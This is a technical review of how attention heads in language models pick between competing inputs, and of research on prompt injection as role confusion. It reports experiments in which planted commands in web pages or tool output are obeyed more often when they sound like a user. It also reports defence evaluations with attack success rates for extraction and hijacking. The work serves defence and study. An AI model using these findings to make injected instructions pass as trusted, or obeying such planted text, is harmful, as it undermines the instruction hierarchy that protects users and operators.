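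The circuit relies mainly on three groups of heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first one and record that the name is a repeat. At the last word of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this record and write a signal into the residual stream. Name-mover heads in later layers then use the signal in their queries when they attend to the names. They copy whichever name they attend to, and on average 0.59 of their attention weight goes to Mary.

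The keys of the two names compete here, and a change in the query shifts attention between them. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another without changing what the first sends elsewhere. They replaced the signal that four S-inhibition heads send to the name movers' queries with the signal from sentences containing three unrelated names. The name movers then gave more weight to the first "John" and less to "Mary", and the model's preference for Mary shrank. The signal carries both John's name and the position of its first mention, and position matters more. Since Wang and colleagues measured weights rather than scores, Mary's usual lead could come from a lower score for John, a higher score for Mary, or both.

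In this circuit, the choice happens before the final competition. The duplicate-token heads find the name to exclude, and the name movers' softmax then gives its weight to the other name. The circuit should therefore fail when both names are repeated. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence like "Mary had a good day" in the middle, GPT-2 small wrongly preferred John in 23% of cases. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The circuit relies on repetition, a cue that usually leads to the right answer. A head that ranked instructions by some cue to their source would have the same weakness if a user could reproduce the cue.

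The account is also incomplete. Removing all the name movers reduced the model's preference for Mary by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The 26 heads in the circuit reproduce 87% of the preference on their own, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers for later work, although the model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first.

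*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) later showed that the signal needs very little information. The paper split each S-inhibition head's OV matrix into components that each write along a single direction. Moving one head's output along one such direction was enough to switch a name mover from one name to the other. Moving it one way suppresses whichever name came first, and moving it the other way suppresses whichever came second. Replacing this signal with the one from a closely matched sentence removed 97.5% of the preference for the right name, but made the model give the other name in only 35% of cases.

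The same signal helps with longer lists. In a second task, the prompt listed some objects, then repeated all but one, and the model had to supply the missing one. Merullo and colleagues combined three directions and found that the resulting space divides into regions, one for each place in the list. Setting the signal to the right region raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model's with four. The regions start to break up at around nine or ten objects. Such a signal could support a rule like "follow the first instruction". To apply a ranking of roles, an earlier part of the model would have to identify which place in the list holds the system's instruction.

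Name movers can also implement opposite rules. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the name task with one about the colours of objects. Repetition determines which token the mover heads ignore in the first task and which they copy in the second, because the signal reaches them through different heads. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) describes heads that pick out list items with a given property. The query encodes the property, and the keys encode what each item is. When the experimenters inserted a query from another prompt and also swapped the items' keys, the head moved its attention to an unrelated item.

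### A "correct answer" mark on the keys

A change in the keys can also change which tokens a head attends to. Kamath and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Just before the model answers "B", a small group of heads attends to the tokens of that option and copies its letter. QK attributions show that these tokens have a "correct answer" feature that raises their attention scores. The heads favour such tokens slightly whatever the query contains, and more strongly when the query indicates that a multiple-choice answer is due.

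These two preferences have the same form as a priority head's fixed bonus $b$ and conditional bonus $c\,b$, but they are for correctness rather than rank.

Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B's tokens and added it to option A or option C, changing only the input to the heads' keys. The model's answer shifted to the option that received the feature. Here too, the options compete in the final heads, but earlier computation determines which one is correct. The feature seems to combine the year 1945 with information from the question about the end of the war. How it does so is unclear, because the features don't capture everything at those positions.

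Open models have similar heads. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes "select-and-copy" heads in models including Llama 3.1 8B. These heads choose an option by its meaning rather than its position in the list. The match between query and key in these heads can reveal a correct answer that the model fails to give.

Answering multiple-choice questions is only a small part of what the Claude head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining a head's behaviour across a large sample of ordinary text. None of the examples that most activated the head was a multiple-choice question. The head also selects labels in a text-classification task and helps with dialogue between two speakers. In each case, its keys respond to features that mark some content as relevant, its queries respond to features indicating that the model is about to produce such content,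 and its OV circuit copies the content the head attends to. The features that mark relevant content in different tasks point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together.

A head like this could in principle also read a mark meaning "instruction to follow" if earlier layers wrote one. None of the published examples contains such a mark. Luger and colleagues have looked closely at only a handful of cases, and their best guess is that the head does one general job.

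They also found a head for which narrow tests were misleading. It measures the width of lines of text, but it also joins the parts of long words and of years that the model reads as two tokens. It attends strongly only to years up to 1986, although its QK attributions on single examples suggested that it would respond to every year from 1000 to 1999.

### The odd one out

Another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends to the item that doesn't belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences claiming that five cities were all in one country, when only four were. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Random choice would pick the foreign city about 20% of the time.

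The foreign city gets the most attention mainly because the head lowers the scores of the country's own cities. Luger and colleagues computed the head's queries for countries and keys for cities, and compared them by cosine similarity. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar (+0.17), so the head's query and key matrices reverse the sign. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

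Softmax turns this into a preference for the foreign city. If the head subtracted 2 from the scores of the four cities that belong and left the foreign city's score unchanged, the foreign city's share of the weight on the five would rise from 0.20 to 0.65. Analyzing that city's edge alone wouldn't reveal the reason, because the change is in the other four scores.

This is a clear case of competition among keys, but the evidence for the mechanism comes from controlled sentences and the geometry of the keys, and the pattern is much less tidy in ordinary text. Removing the foreign city and measuring which keys receive its attention weight would test an if-else rule more directly.

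The winning token's own meaning may be irrelevant. In a text about a trip to Zambia that mentions Ivory Coast once, the head put 0.87 of its weight from "Ivory" on the word "a" in an unrelated remark about having "a real laugh". QK attributions traced this to a feature for Zambia at that "a". An earlier head had attended from the "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written the feature at the "a". The later head thus responded to a mismatch between Ivory Coast and Zambia.

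Luger and colleagues tested this by changing the country in the text. With Zambia in place of Ivory Coast, the weight on "a" fell to 0.08, and with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, it was 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so a mismatch alone doesn't explain the original 0.87. An earlier head could similarly record the authority of a system rule on a full stop or a line break, and a search limited to the rule's own words would then miss it.

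*HeadVis* leaves open how often heads use key competition for if-else rules, because Luger and colleagues have so far studied only single edges.

### Heads that check whether two things agree

Claude 3.5 Haiku also has heads that detect a kind of conflict, though in factual statements rather than between instructions. Kamath and colleagues asked it yes-or-no questions about whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. At the colour word, concordance heads attend back to "banana" if the colour fits, and write features for plausible properties, which lead to "Yes". Discordance heads attend back to "banana" if the colour doesn't fit, and write features for discordant statements, which lead to "No".

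Within each head, the key for "banana" competes with all the other keys, and the colour in the query determines whether it wins. The choice between "Yes" and "No" comes afterwards, from the combined outputs of different heads. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either type also reversed the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention, possibly because a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct but can fail on any one.

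The same heads respond to arithmetic. Asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the model attends from "23" to "5" through the concordance heads. If a 6 replaces the 5, it attends through the discordance heads instead. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence in either task that the model first works out the right answer and then compares. The heads check directly whether the two tokens fit together. A head that compared "English" in a system message with "French" in a user's message could work the same way, and its output could be the conflict signal that a priority head needs. But the tests covered only facts and sums, where neither side has authority over the other.

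### Remembered facts against the text

Other research uses prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave models 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". GPT-2 small copied in 96% of cases.

A few heads in later layers contribute most to the outcome. Some favour "Apple" and others favour "Google", but all of them attend mainly to "Google", although Ortu and colleagues expected the two groups to attend to different places. The heads that favour "Google" copy it, and those that favour "Apple" lower its score. The groups therefore differ in what they write, and the two answers don't compete as keys, since "Apple" isn't in the prompt and has no key.

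The two heads that suppress copying most strongly are head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11. Wang and colleagues had already found that both heads make the correct name less likely in sentences about Mary and John. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the first head does. If earlier layers favour a word that already appears in the text, the head attends to that word and makes it less likely. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. Copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on ordinary web text. Keys do compete in this head, with the model's current best guess supplying the query, but the head makes the winning word less likely.

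Ortu and colleagues confirmed the role of these heads by multiplying their attention weight on the copied word by 5. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and extended it to a newer model.

| Model | Change | Factual answers before | Factual answers after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | two weights × 5 | 4% | 50% |
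| Pythia-6.9B | three weights × 5 | 30% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | two weights × 5, or one copying head's weight set to 0 | 15% | 22% |

This intervention can't show competition among keys, because it changes some attention weights after softmax and leaves the others unchanged. For instance, it raises a weight of 0.3 to 1.5, which no change to the keys could do because softmax weights can't exceed 1.

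The small gain in Llama 3.1 8B suggests that specialised heads matter less in that model, or that the method for finding them works poorly there. Dotsinski and colleagues also found a fault in the original data. Every prompt was supposed to concern a fact that the model knew, but GPT-2 small ranked the right answer first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. The main results for the two older models still held after they fixed this. *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* also confirms that the competition in GPT-2 occurs mostly in later layers and depends on a subset of attention heads.

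Wording had as large an effect as the intervention. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the factual answer 49.8% of the time with its attention unchanged. Much of the original effect came from the repeated wording, which makes copying more likely.

In a further replication, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) put the true statement in the prompt instead of the false one. Strengthening the heads lowered GPT-2 small's rate of correct answers to below 90% when the weights were 5 times as large and below 70% at 10 times. This changed the interpretation, because strengthening heads that suppressed only falsehoods should have done no harm. The heads oppose copying in general, whether or not the copied word is true.

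The rise in factual answers also depended on whether the subject's name gave away the answer. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the name contained the right answer, as "Honda Aviator" does. With the weights multiplied by 10, the model gave the factual answer for 71% of these prompts and for only 23% of the rest. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads favoured the fact for certain kinds of answer and the prompt for others. Similarly, a head that seems to favour a system rule about language might not favour one about length or tone.

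### Conflicting examples

Examples that disagree with each other are closer to conflicting instructions, because both sides are in the prompt and have keys. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on two tasks. In one, each example applies the same unknown arithmetic operation, and the model has to infer it and use it on a new case. In the other, the examples translate invented words. Without examples, the models do no better than chance.

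Jiao and colleagues then made one of the examples follow a different rule, such as multiplication when the others used addition. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. It fell even when there were seven correct examples and only one corrupted one. In the arithmetic task, when Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one because of the corrupted example, the new answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time. The size of the drop also depended on the corrupted example's position, which should have been irrelevant.

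The paper identifies two kinds of head that contribute to these errors. Vulnerability heads, mostly in early and middle layers, attend heavily to certain positions and change their output a lot when an example there is corrupted. Susceptible heads, mostly in late layers, show the largest drop in support for the correct rule over the corrupted one. Switching off five to ten heads of either kind usually improved accuracy, while switching off random heads made it slightly worse. The best result was a relative improvement of 11.1% in Llama-3.2-3B, which would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 56%. The gain in Qwen3-4B never exceeded 1.9%.

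Position seems to be the deciding factor in the vulnerability heads, but these experiments don't establish that it works through competition among keys. Switching off a head removes its entire output, which doesn't show why the head attended where it did. A head's attention to an example was also only weakly related to how much the head's output changed when that example was corrupted.

Linear probes trained to detect each rule in the residual stream found both the correct and the corrupted rule in the middle layers, but strong predictions for either appeared only in late layers. Both rules reach the later layers, so the corrupted rule doesn't win by keeping the correct one from being read. Some late heads then give the correct rule less support. Switching off vulnerability heads in Qwen3-4B reduced this effect in the strongest susceptible heads, which suggests part of the late error begins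 with what earlier heads attend to.

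## Does a model mark which text came from whom?

A key can carry a priority bonus only if the vector at that token contains some information about who wrote the text. In the standard design, attention heads have to copy that information from the role tag. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the information reaching the token depends mostly on the text's style and its position in the input, and only weakly on its tag.

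### Probes that can learn only the tag

A linear probe trained on ordinary chats could learn the style of the text and ignore the tags, because text inside user tags also sounds like a user. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, avoided this by wrapping each of 250 passages of web text in the tags of five roles: system, user, tool, assistant and reasoning. (Many recent models write out their reasoning in a separate tagged section before they reply.) Every passage appears under every tag, so the probe can't use its content to predict the role. They also padded some of the prompts so that the probe couldn't rely on position, and left out the tag tokens themselves.

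At each layer, the probe learns a vector $w_r$ and a constant $c_r$ for each role $r$. It turns the residual stream vector $x$ at a token into a probability for each role:

$$
P(r \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot x + c_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot x + c_{r'})} .
$$

Ye and colleagues called the probability of the user role "Userness", the probability of the system role "Systemness", and so on. They then applied the probes to real conversations, which the probes had not been trained on.

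### Style outweighs the tag

One conversation was a short exchange with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes. Ye and colleagues ran it through the model with its correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table gives the average probability of each piece of text's original role.

| Original role | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
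| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |

The probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet it still identified the reasoning as reasoning after the tags were removed. Even inside user tags, the reasoning had a Userness of only 2%. The model seems to represent "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way.

For the travel assistant, the important case is text in a tool's output that sounds as if a user wrote it. Ye and colleagues took user messages from 200 real conversations and compared the messages' readings when placed in user tags and in tool tags.

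| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Style had far more effect than the tag. The tag raised Toolness by 6 to 15 points on every model, but if the tag alone determined the result, the last two columns would be close to 0% and 100%. The pattern was similar from the early layers onwards.

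Tags can still matter a lot for behaviour. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that, with the visible text held fixed, much of an instruction's authority comes from the genuine tag token's learned vector in three of four model families.

For the system role, position matters more than style. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system message about 100 tokens in. That message's Systemness was only about 5%, while untagged text at the start scored close to 100%. Systemness fell steadily as text got further from the start. They ran this test only on gpt-oss-20b. If other models behave the same way, the travel company's English-only rule would look like system text because it comes first, and would look less like system text if the company put three pages of booking conditions above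 it.

### A sound ranking with a wrong label

In the four-key example, user text scores 6 and tool text scores 3. Suppose the German sentence on the web page sounds like a customer's request, and the head scores it as user text. This hardly matters while the company's rule is present, because the rule still gets 0.91 of the weight. Without the rule, the German sentence's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.50, equal to that of the customer's request for French. The web page comes after the customer's message, so if the later of two user instructions gets a recency bonus of 3 points, as in the earlier example, the German sentence's weight rises to 0.95.

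This head correctly ranks system text above user text and user text above tool text, with wide gaps between them. Wider gaps wouldn't help, because they would only give more authority to text that the model had mistaken for the system's.

The opposite fault produces the same attention weights. Suppose the German sentence has the correct tool label, but the head gives user text no bonus over tool text. Both then score 6, and French and German again get half the weight each. Swapping part of a key, as Lee and colleagues did, would distinguish the two faults. If we gave the German sentence the role part of a key from genuine tool text, its weight would drop to 0.05 if the label had been wrong, and stay at 0.50 if the head ranked user and tool text equally.

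Ye and colleagues think the main fault is in the labels. To test this, they planted one fixed command in web pages that an agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise, and varied only the text around the command. They measured the Userness of the command's own words before the agent began its response. Over 1,000 trials, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the lowest-Userness group and 70% in the highest. In a regression that also accounted for the kind of surrounding text, the odds that the agent obeyed were about 1.8 times as high for each ten-point rise in Userness.

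The same probes can partly predict which instruction a model follows when system and user instructions conflict. On 160 conflicts built from the prompts of Geng and colleagues, the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted with an AUC of 0.74 whether the model would follow the user's instruction. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The number of tokens alone gave an AUC of 0.59.

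In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, tried an adapted version of the probes on two other models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They tested how well Systemness separates planted instructions from harmless text. For instructions that the model followed, the AUC was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma. For those it didn't follow, the AUC was 0.63 and 0.76, so on Gemma Systemness is little help in predicting which attacks work. A measure of how far attention moves away from the trusted instruction did better on the successful attacks, with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.89. That is about what one would expect if the label is one of several things that determine where heads attend.

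All of these results are correlations. Text that raises a command's Userness might also make the command more prominent or more plausible, and either could make the agent obey. Some failures also seem to have little to do with labels. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues on 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B encountered a planted instruction and a probe detected it. In 47% of them, the model wrote that there was a risk but took no defensive action. A model could detect an attack without identifying who wrote it, but it's hard to see how a better label would have helped in those turns.

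### What a probe can't show about use

A probe can show that some direction in the residual stream carries information about roles, but not that any head reads it. A head with 128-dimensional keys can read at most 128 directions out of what may be thousands, and the role direction may not be among them. The same limit applies to probes that predict which instruction the model will follow.

The probabilities also don't determine how much attention scores differ. A head that reads the direction strongly could turn even a rise in Toolness from 4% to 20% into a gap of several points.

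A low probe reading also doesn't prove that the label is missing. Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured a System Authority Delta of +0.20 for gpt-oss-20b with position held fixed, so the system tag must have some effect on what the model does. Yet in the shuffled conversations, a system tag barely changed Systemness. Perhaps the model represents the tag in a direction that the probe didn't find, or later heads attend to the tag tokens themselves, which the probes leave out.

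### Shortcuts that training rewards

A model may learn to rely on style and position even when role tags are available, because training often rewards this just as well. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on that of Wallace and colleagues. They then gave it system messages that forbade certain advice, and added a sentence lifting the ban either in the user's message, where it has no authority, or in the system message, where it does. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Before the fine-tuning, the figures were 100% and 74%. Training on the hierarchy had made the source of the sentence almost irrelevant to whether the model refused, probably because the model had learned to refuse whenever a sentence of that kind appeared.

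Attacks in the training data always came from the user, so a model could do well by memorising them. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read as either data or a request. For instance, the system message asks the model to classify whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical". They then tested the fine-tuned model on attacks that were not in its training data.

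The fine-tuned model did well on some attacks and badly on others, depending on the type of task. Swapping the contents of the system and user messages barely changed its output. It had learned to treat certain tasks as instructions regardless of which message they came from. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance from 33% to 96% on one set of attempts to extract the system message.

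The improved model had a different weakness. It was right every time in a simplified test, but its accuracy fell below 50% when general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the task. Each token has a position number, and increasing the task's position numbers without adding any words also made the model gradually stop treating the task as an instruction. This is better evidence than a probe reading because changing the position alone changed the model's behaviour.

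Their remedy makes position a more reliable clue by leaving a gap in the numbering between the two messages. If the system message ends at position $k$, the first user token gets position $k + 1 + d$, with $d$ set to 256 or 512. Using the original training examples, they compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with fine-tuning that also adjusted the vectors of the tag tokens.

| Share of attacks resisted | Ordinary | Adjusted tags | Position gap |
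| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, extraction | 33% | 35% | 62% |
| Llama, hijacking | 33% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma, extraction | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| Gemma, hijacking | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The Gemma model here is Gemma-2-9B. Like Gemma-3, it has no system role, so the researchers added one. On an easier set of attacks, the gap made Llama slightly worse, at 85% compared with 90% without it.

A gap still shows only how far away text is, not who wrote it. With a gap of 512, system text is always more than 512 positions from the reply, but so is the opening of a 600-token user message. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues more generally that position encodes where a token is, not whether its source is trusted, and that an attacker can copy markers made of ordinary text.

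### A label on every token

Another approach is to have the software supply the label, since it knows where each message came from. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, or ISE, add a learned vector to every token according to its role, which can be system, user, data or output. "French" in the customer's message then enters the model as a different vector from "French" in the company's. If $e_i$ is the token's usual vector and $u_{\text{role}(i)}$ is the vector for its role, a first-layer attention score becomes (leaving out normalisation and position)

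$$
s_i = \frac{q \cdot W_K e_i}{\sqrt d} + \frac{q \cdot W_K u_{\text{role}(i)}}{\sqrt d} .
$$

The right-hand side is a relevance term plus a role bonus, which is the form a priority head needs. No earlier head has to copy information from the tag. The model still has to learn a useful bonus, which the design doesn't guarantee.

In two benchmarks, Wu and colleagues found that ISE raised the average share of attacks resisted by up to 15.75 and 18.68 percentage points. The gain was smaller when the training data already contained attacks, with resistance rising from 99.2% to 99.8% for familiar kinds of attack and from 82.9% to 90.3% for new variants. They tested models with 8 or 13 billion parameters, only in single-turn chats, and report limited robustness against attackers who adapt to the defence. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends ISE with a second learned vector for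 each role.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) uses only two labels, instruction and data, and marks data tokens by rotating their vectors instead of adding a vector to them. It splits each data token's vector into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The result is at right angles to the vector the same token has in an instruction. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters, and the model learns to use it during ordinary fine-tuning with no attack examples.

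The main test of ASIDE inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 points on Llama 2 7B, 44.1 on Mistral 7B, and amounts in between on four other models. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. But ASIDE made no difference on one benchmark of direct attacks, and Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with it on some of the indirect ones.

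ISE brought no consistent gain in these tests. On Llama-2-13B, using versions of the same benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that it lowered attack success by about 16 points, while Zverev and colleagues found a drop of only about 1 point. Differences in the fine-tuning data or settings may explain the gap, but neither paper shows whether they do.

Probes suggest one reason why ASIDE did better. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the input under both methods. With ISE, its accuracy fell in later layers to about the level of an ordinary model, while ASIDE kept the highest accuracy throughout. This matters for a priority rule, because a head in a late layer can only use a label that is still there. (The ordinary model's accuracy was also fairly good after several layers. It had special markers and a prompt explaining which part was data, and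 the probe's training set contained deliberately difficult prompts. So a conventional model can represent this distinction to some extent, even if style dominates the readings of Ye and colleagues.)

Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the label affects behaviour. They left the inserted instruction in the data part but gave its tokens the unrotated vectors that instructions have. The model then carried it out almost twice as often, although the words and their positions were the same. This shows that the model uses the label, but not that attention heads use it to rank keys, since an MLP layer could also read it. ASIDE doesn't yet cover the distinction between system and user text, or conversations of more than one turn.

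### A bonus built into the attention scores

A design from September 2026 supplies both the label and the bonus. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, add a role vector to each token, as in ISE, and also add a number to every attention score according to the roles at both ends of the edge:

$$
s_{ti} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt d} + B_{\text{role}(t),\, \text{role}(i)} .
$$

The matrix $B$ has 16 entries, which all heads and layers share. The two entries for the assistant's tokens and the user's tokens attending to untrusted text start the final stage of training at a large negative number. The other 14 start at zero.

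The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B on three test sets. The training data resembled only the first of them, SEP.

| Version | SEP | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 32.5% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Fine-tuned without labels or bias | 0.8% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuned with labels and bias | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same model with the bias set to zero | 72.0% | 89.7% | 67.6% |

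Fine-tuning alone accounted for most of the improvement, and the new parts mainly helped on unfamiliar attacks. In the last row, which keeps the role vectors but removes the bias, the model was far more vulnerable than the original. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a label in the token's vector isn't enough and that suppression needs a gate in the attention scores. That may be too strong, because they removed the bias only after training. During training, the bias blocked most attention to untrusted text, so there was little pressure on the model to learn what the label meant. ASIDE has no such bias, and its label does change behaviour.

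The design shows that a role bonus in the attention scores can block instructions from an untrusted source, but it suppresses everything with the untrusted label, whether or not it conflicts with anything. In the training examples, only the planted instruction had that label, and the text around it was labeled as the user's. A real travel assistant would have to label the whole web page as untrusted, and would lose the museums' opening hours along with the German sentence. The entries for system and user text start at zero, so the attack tests don't show whether a learned bonus could make the company's rule override the customer's request.

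## What happens inside a model when instructions conflict?

Ordinary models have no role bonus built into their attention scores. They learn any ranking they apply during training, and researchers have to look for it in the activations. Two groups have done this in Llama-3.1-8B. The model followed the system instruction in only 10% of the conflicts that Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave it. Both groups can use a linear probe to predict which instruction the reply will follow before the model starts writing, but neither has identified the components that determine this.

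### Predicting the winner

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, expanded Geng and colleagues' set of conflicts to 120,000 prompts. The instructions concern language, word count, sentence count, which keywords to use and how often. Each conflict comes in the four framings Geng and colleagues used: system against user, and the three social ones (CEO, *Nature* and expert majority).

Zeng labelled each prompt by whether the reply followed the favoured side (the system, the CEO and so on), the other side, or neither. The probes predicted that label from the activations at the prompt's last token. Their performance rose sharply over the early layers and levelled off at about layer 10 of 32, with an AUC above 0.89 in every framing.

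That AUC is less impressive than it looks. Zeng pooled the three outcomes into a single AUC, so a probe can score well just by giving the most common outcome a high probability. If 80% of replies followed the user and the other two outcomes had 10% each, a probe that ignored the activations and always gave those three probabilities would score 0.85. The rise over the early layers shows that the probes do learn something from the activations, but that could be as simple as the topic of the conflict.

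Zeng also compared the directions that the probes learned. The three social framings had similar directions for "the favoured side wins", while the system-user direction had a cosine similarity of about zero with all of them. Llama-3.1-8B therefore doesn't seem to treat the system role as another kind of social authority, which fits its very different behaviour in the two cases. However, only the system-user prompts put one of the two instructions in a system message, and the probes may have detected that difference in layout.

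### How much the prompt gives away

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested how well one could predict the outcome without looking inside the model. They trained a classifier on which conflict each prompt contained, which side was in the system message, and how each of the two instructions was worded. Its balanced accuracy was 0.80, where guessing would give 0.5. The best probe on the activations at the end of the prompt reached 0.97, at layer 26. With shuffled labels, accuracy dropped to about 0.5.

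The 17-point gap is evidence that the activations hold more than those four facts, but the classifier probably understates how well the outcome can be predicted from the prompt alone. It adds up a fixed amount for each fact, and the amount for the direction of the conflict is the same across all 41 conflicts. Suppose the model always follows an instruction to use plain English over one to use JSON, and an instruction to use English over one to use Spanish, whichever message contains them. The system message then wins the first conflict only when it contains the plain English instruction, which is the second of its pair, and wins the other only when it contains the English instruction, which is the first of its pair. No shared amount fits both, for the same reason that fixed amounts failed in the HOST and GUEST example. A probe that only recognised the words of the system message could predict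 both correctly, even if the activations showed no sign of a conflict being settled.

Results from two other models give more reason for caution. The best probes reached 0.95 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.75 and 0.77 from the four facts alone. But the Qwen figure comes from the last token of the finished reply, when the model has already written its JSON or plain English. Probes also did well at the last token of the system message when trained there. The user's instruction comes after that token, so the model can't have resolved the conflict yet, and the probe must be relying on which system instructions tend to lose.

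Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on one category of conflict and tested them on others, where a general signal for "the system wins" should still appear. Average accuracy was 0.50 on Qwen and 0.56 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 within a category.

A model can also encode information clearly but make little use of it. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested 20 system prompts on 17 models. Probes could identify the type of system prompt at every layer. But in the 14 smaller models, safety instructions noticeably changed the activations in only 7.3% of layers on average, compared with 50.3% for instructions to adopt a persona. The queries were ordinary, so the safety instructions had little to forbid, and the similarity measure barely registers small changes. Still, the probes' success did not show how much the model's processing had changed.

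### What each instruction contributes to the first word

Probes don't connect the outcome to the words of either instruction. For that, Zeng used span attribution, which measures the direct contribution of a stretch of prompt, through attention heads, to the score of an output token. Let $t$ be the last position of the prompt, $y$ the first token that the model predicts, and $u_y$ the vector that converts the residual stream into a score for $y$. The contribution of span $A$, summed over its tokens and over every head $h$ in every layer, is

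$$
C_A = \sum_{i \in A} \sum_{h} a^{(h)}_{ti} \; u_y \cdot W^{(h)}_O v^{(h)}_i .
$$

Zeng then turned the two instructions' contributions into shares, $S_A = C_A/(C_A + C_B)$ and $S_B = C_B/(C_A + C_B)$. If the company's rule adds 2 to the score of "Here" and the customer's request subtracts 1 from it, the shares are 2 and −1.

| | System against user | Majority against minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
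| Favoured span's share is at least as large | 6.5% | 71.0% |
| The two spans push in opposite directions | 25.6% | 16.4% |
| Favoured span has the positive share, when they do | 10.9% | 71.7% |

Zeng interprets opposite signs as evidence that the model has detected a conflict. On that reading, Llama-3.1-8B detects system-user conflicts more often than social ones but rarely resolves them in the system's favour.

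However, the difference between the shares, $(C_A - C_B)/(C_A + C_B)$, is positive whenever $C_A$ is larger than $C_B$ in absolute value, even when $C_A$ is negative. Suppose the model writes "Voici" although the company's rule lowered that word's score by 3 and the customer's request raised it by 1. The shares are 1.5 for the system instruction and −0.5 for the user's, so the system instruction is counted as winning even though it lost. The 6.5% is therefore best read as how often the system instruction's direct effect on the chosen word, positive or negative, was at least as large as the user's.

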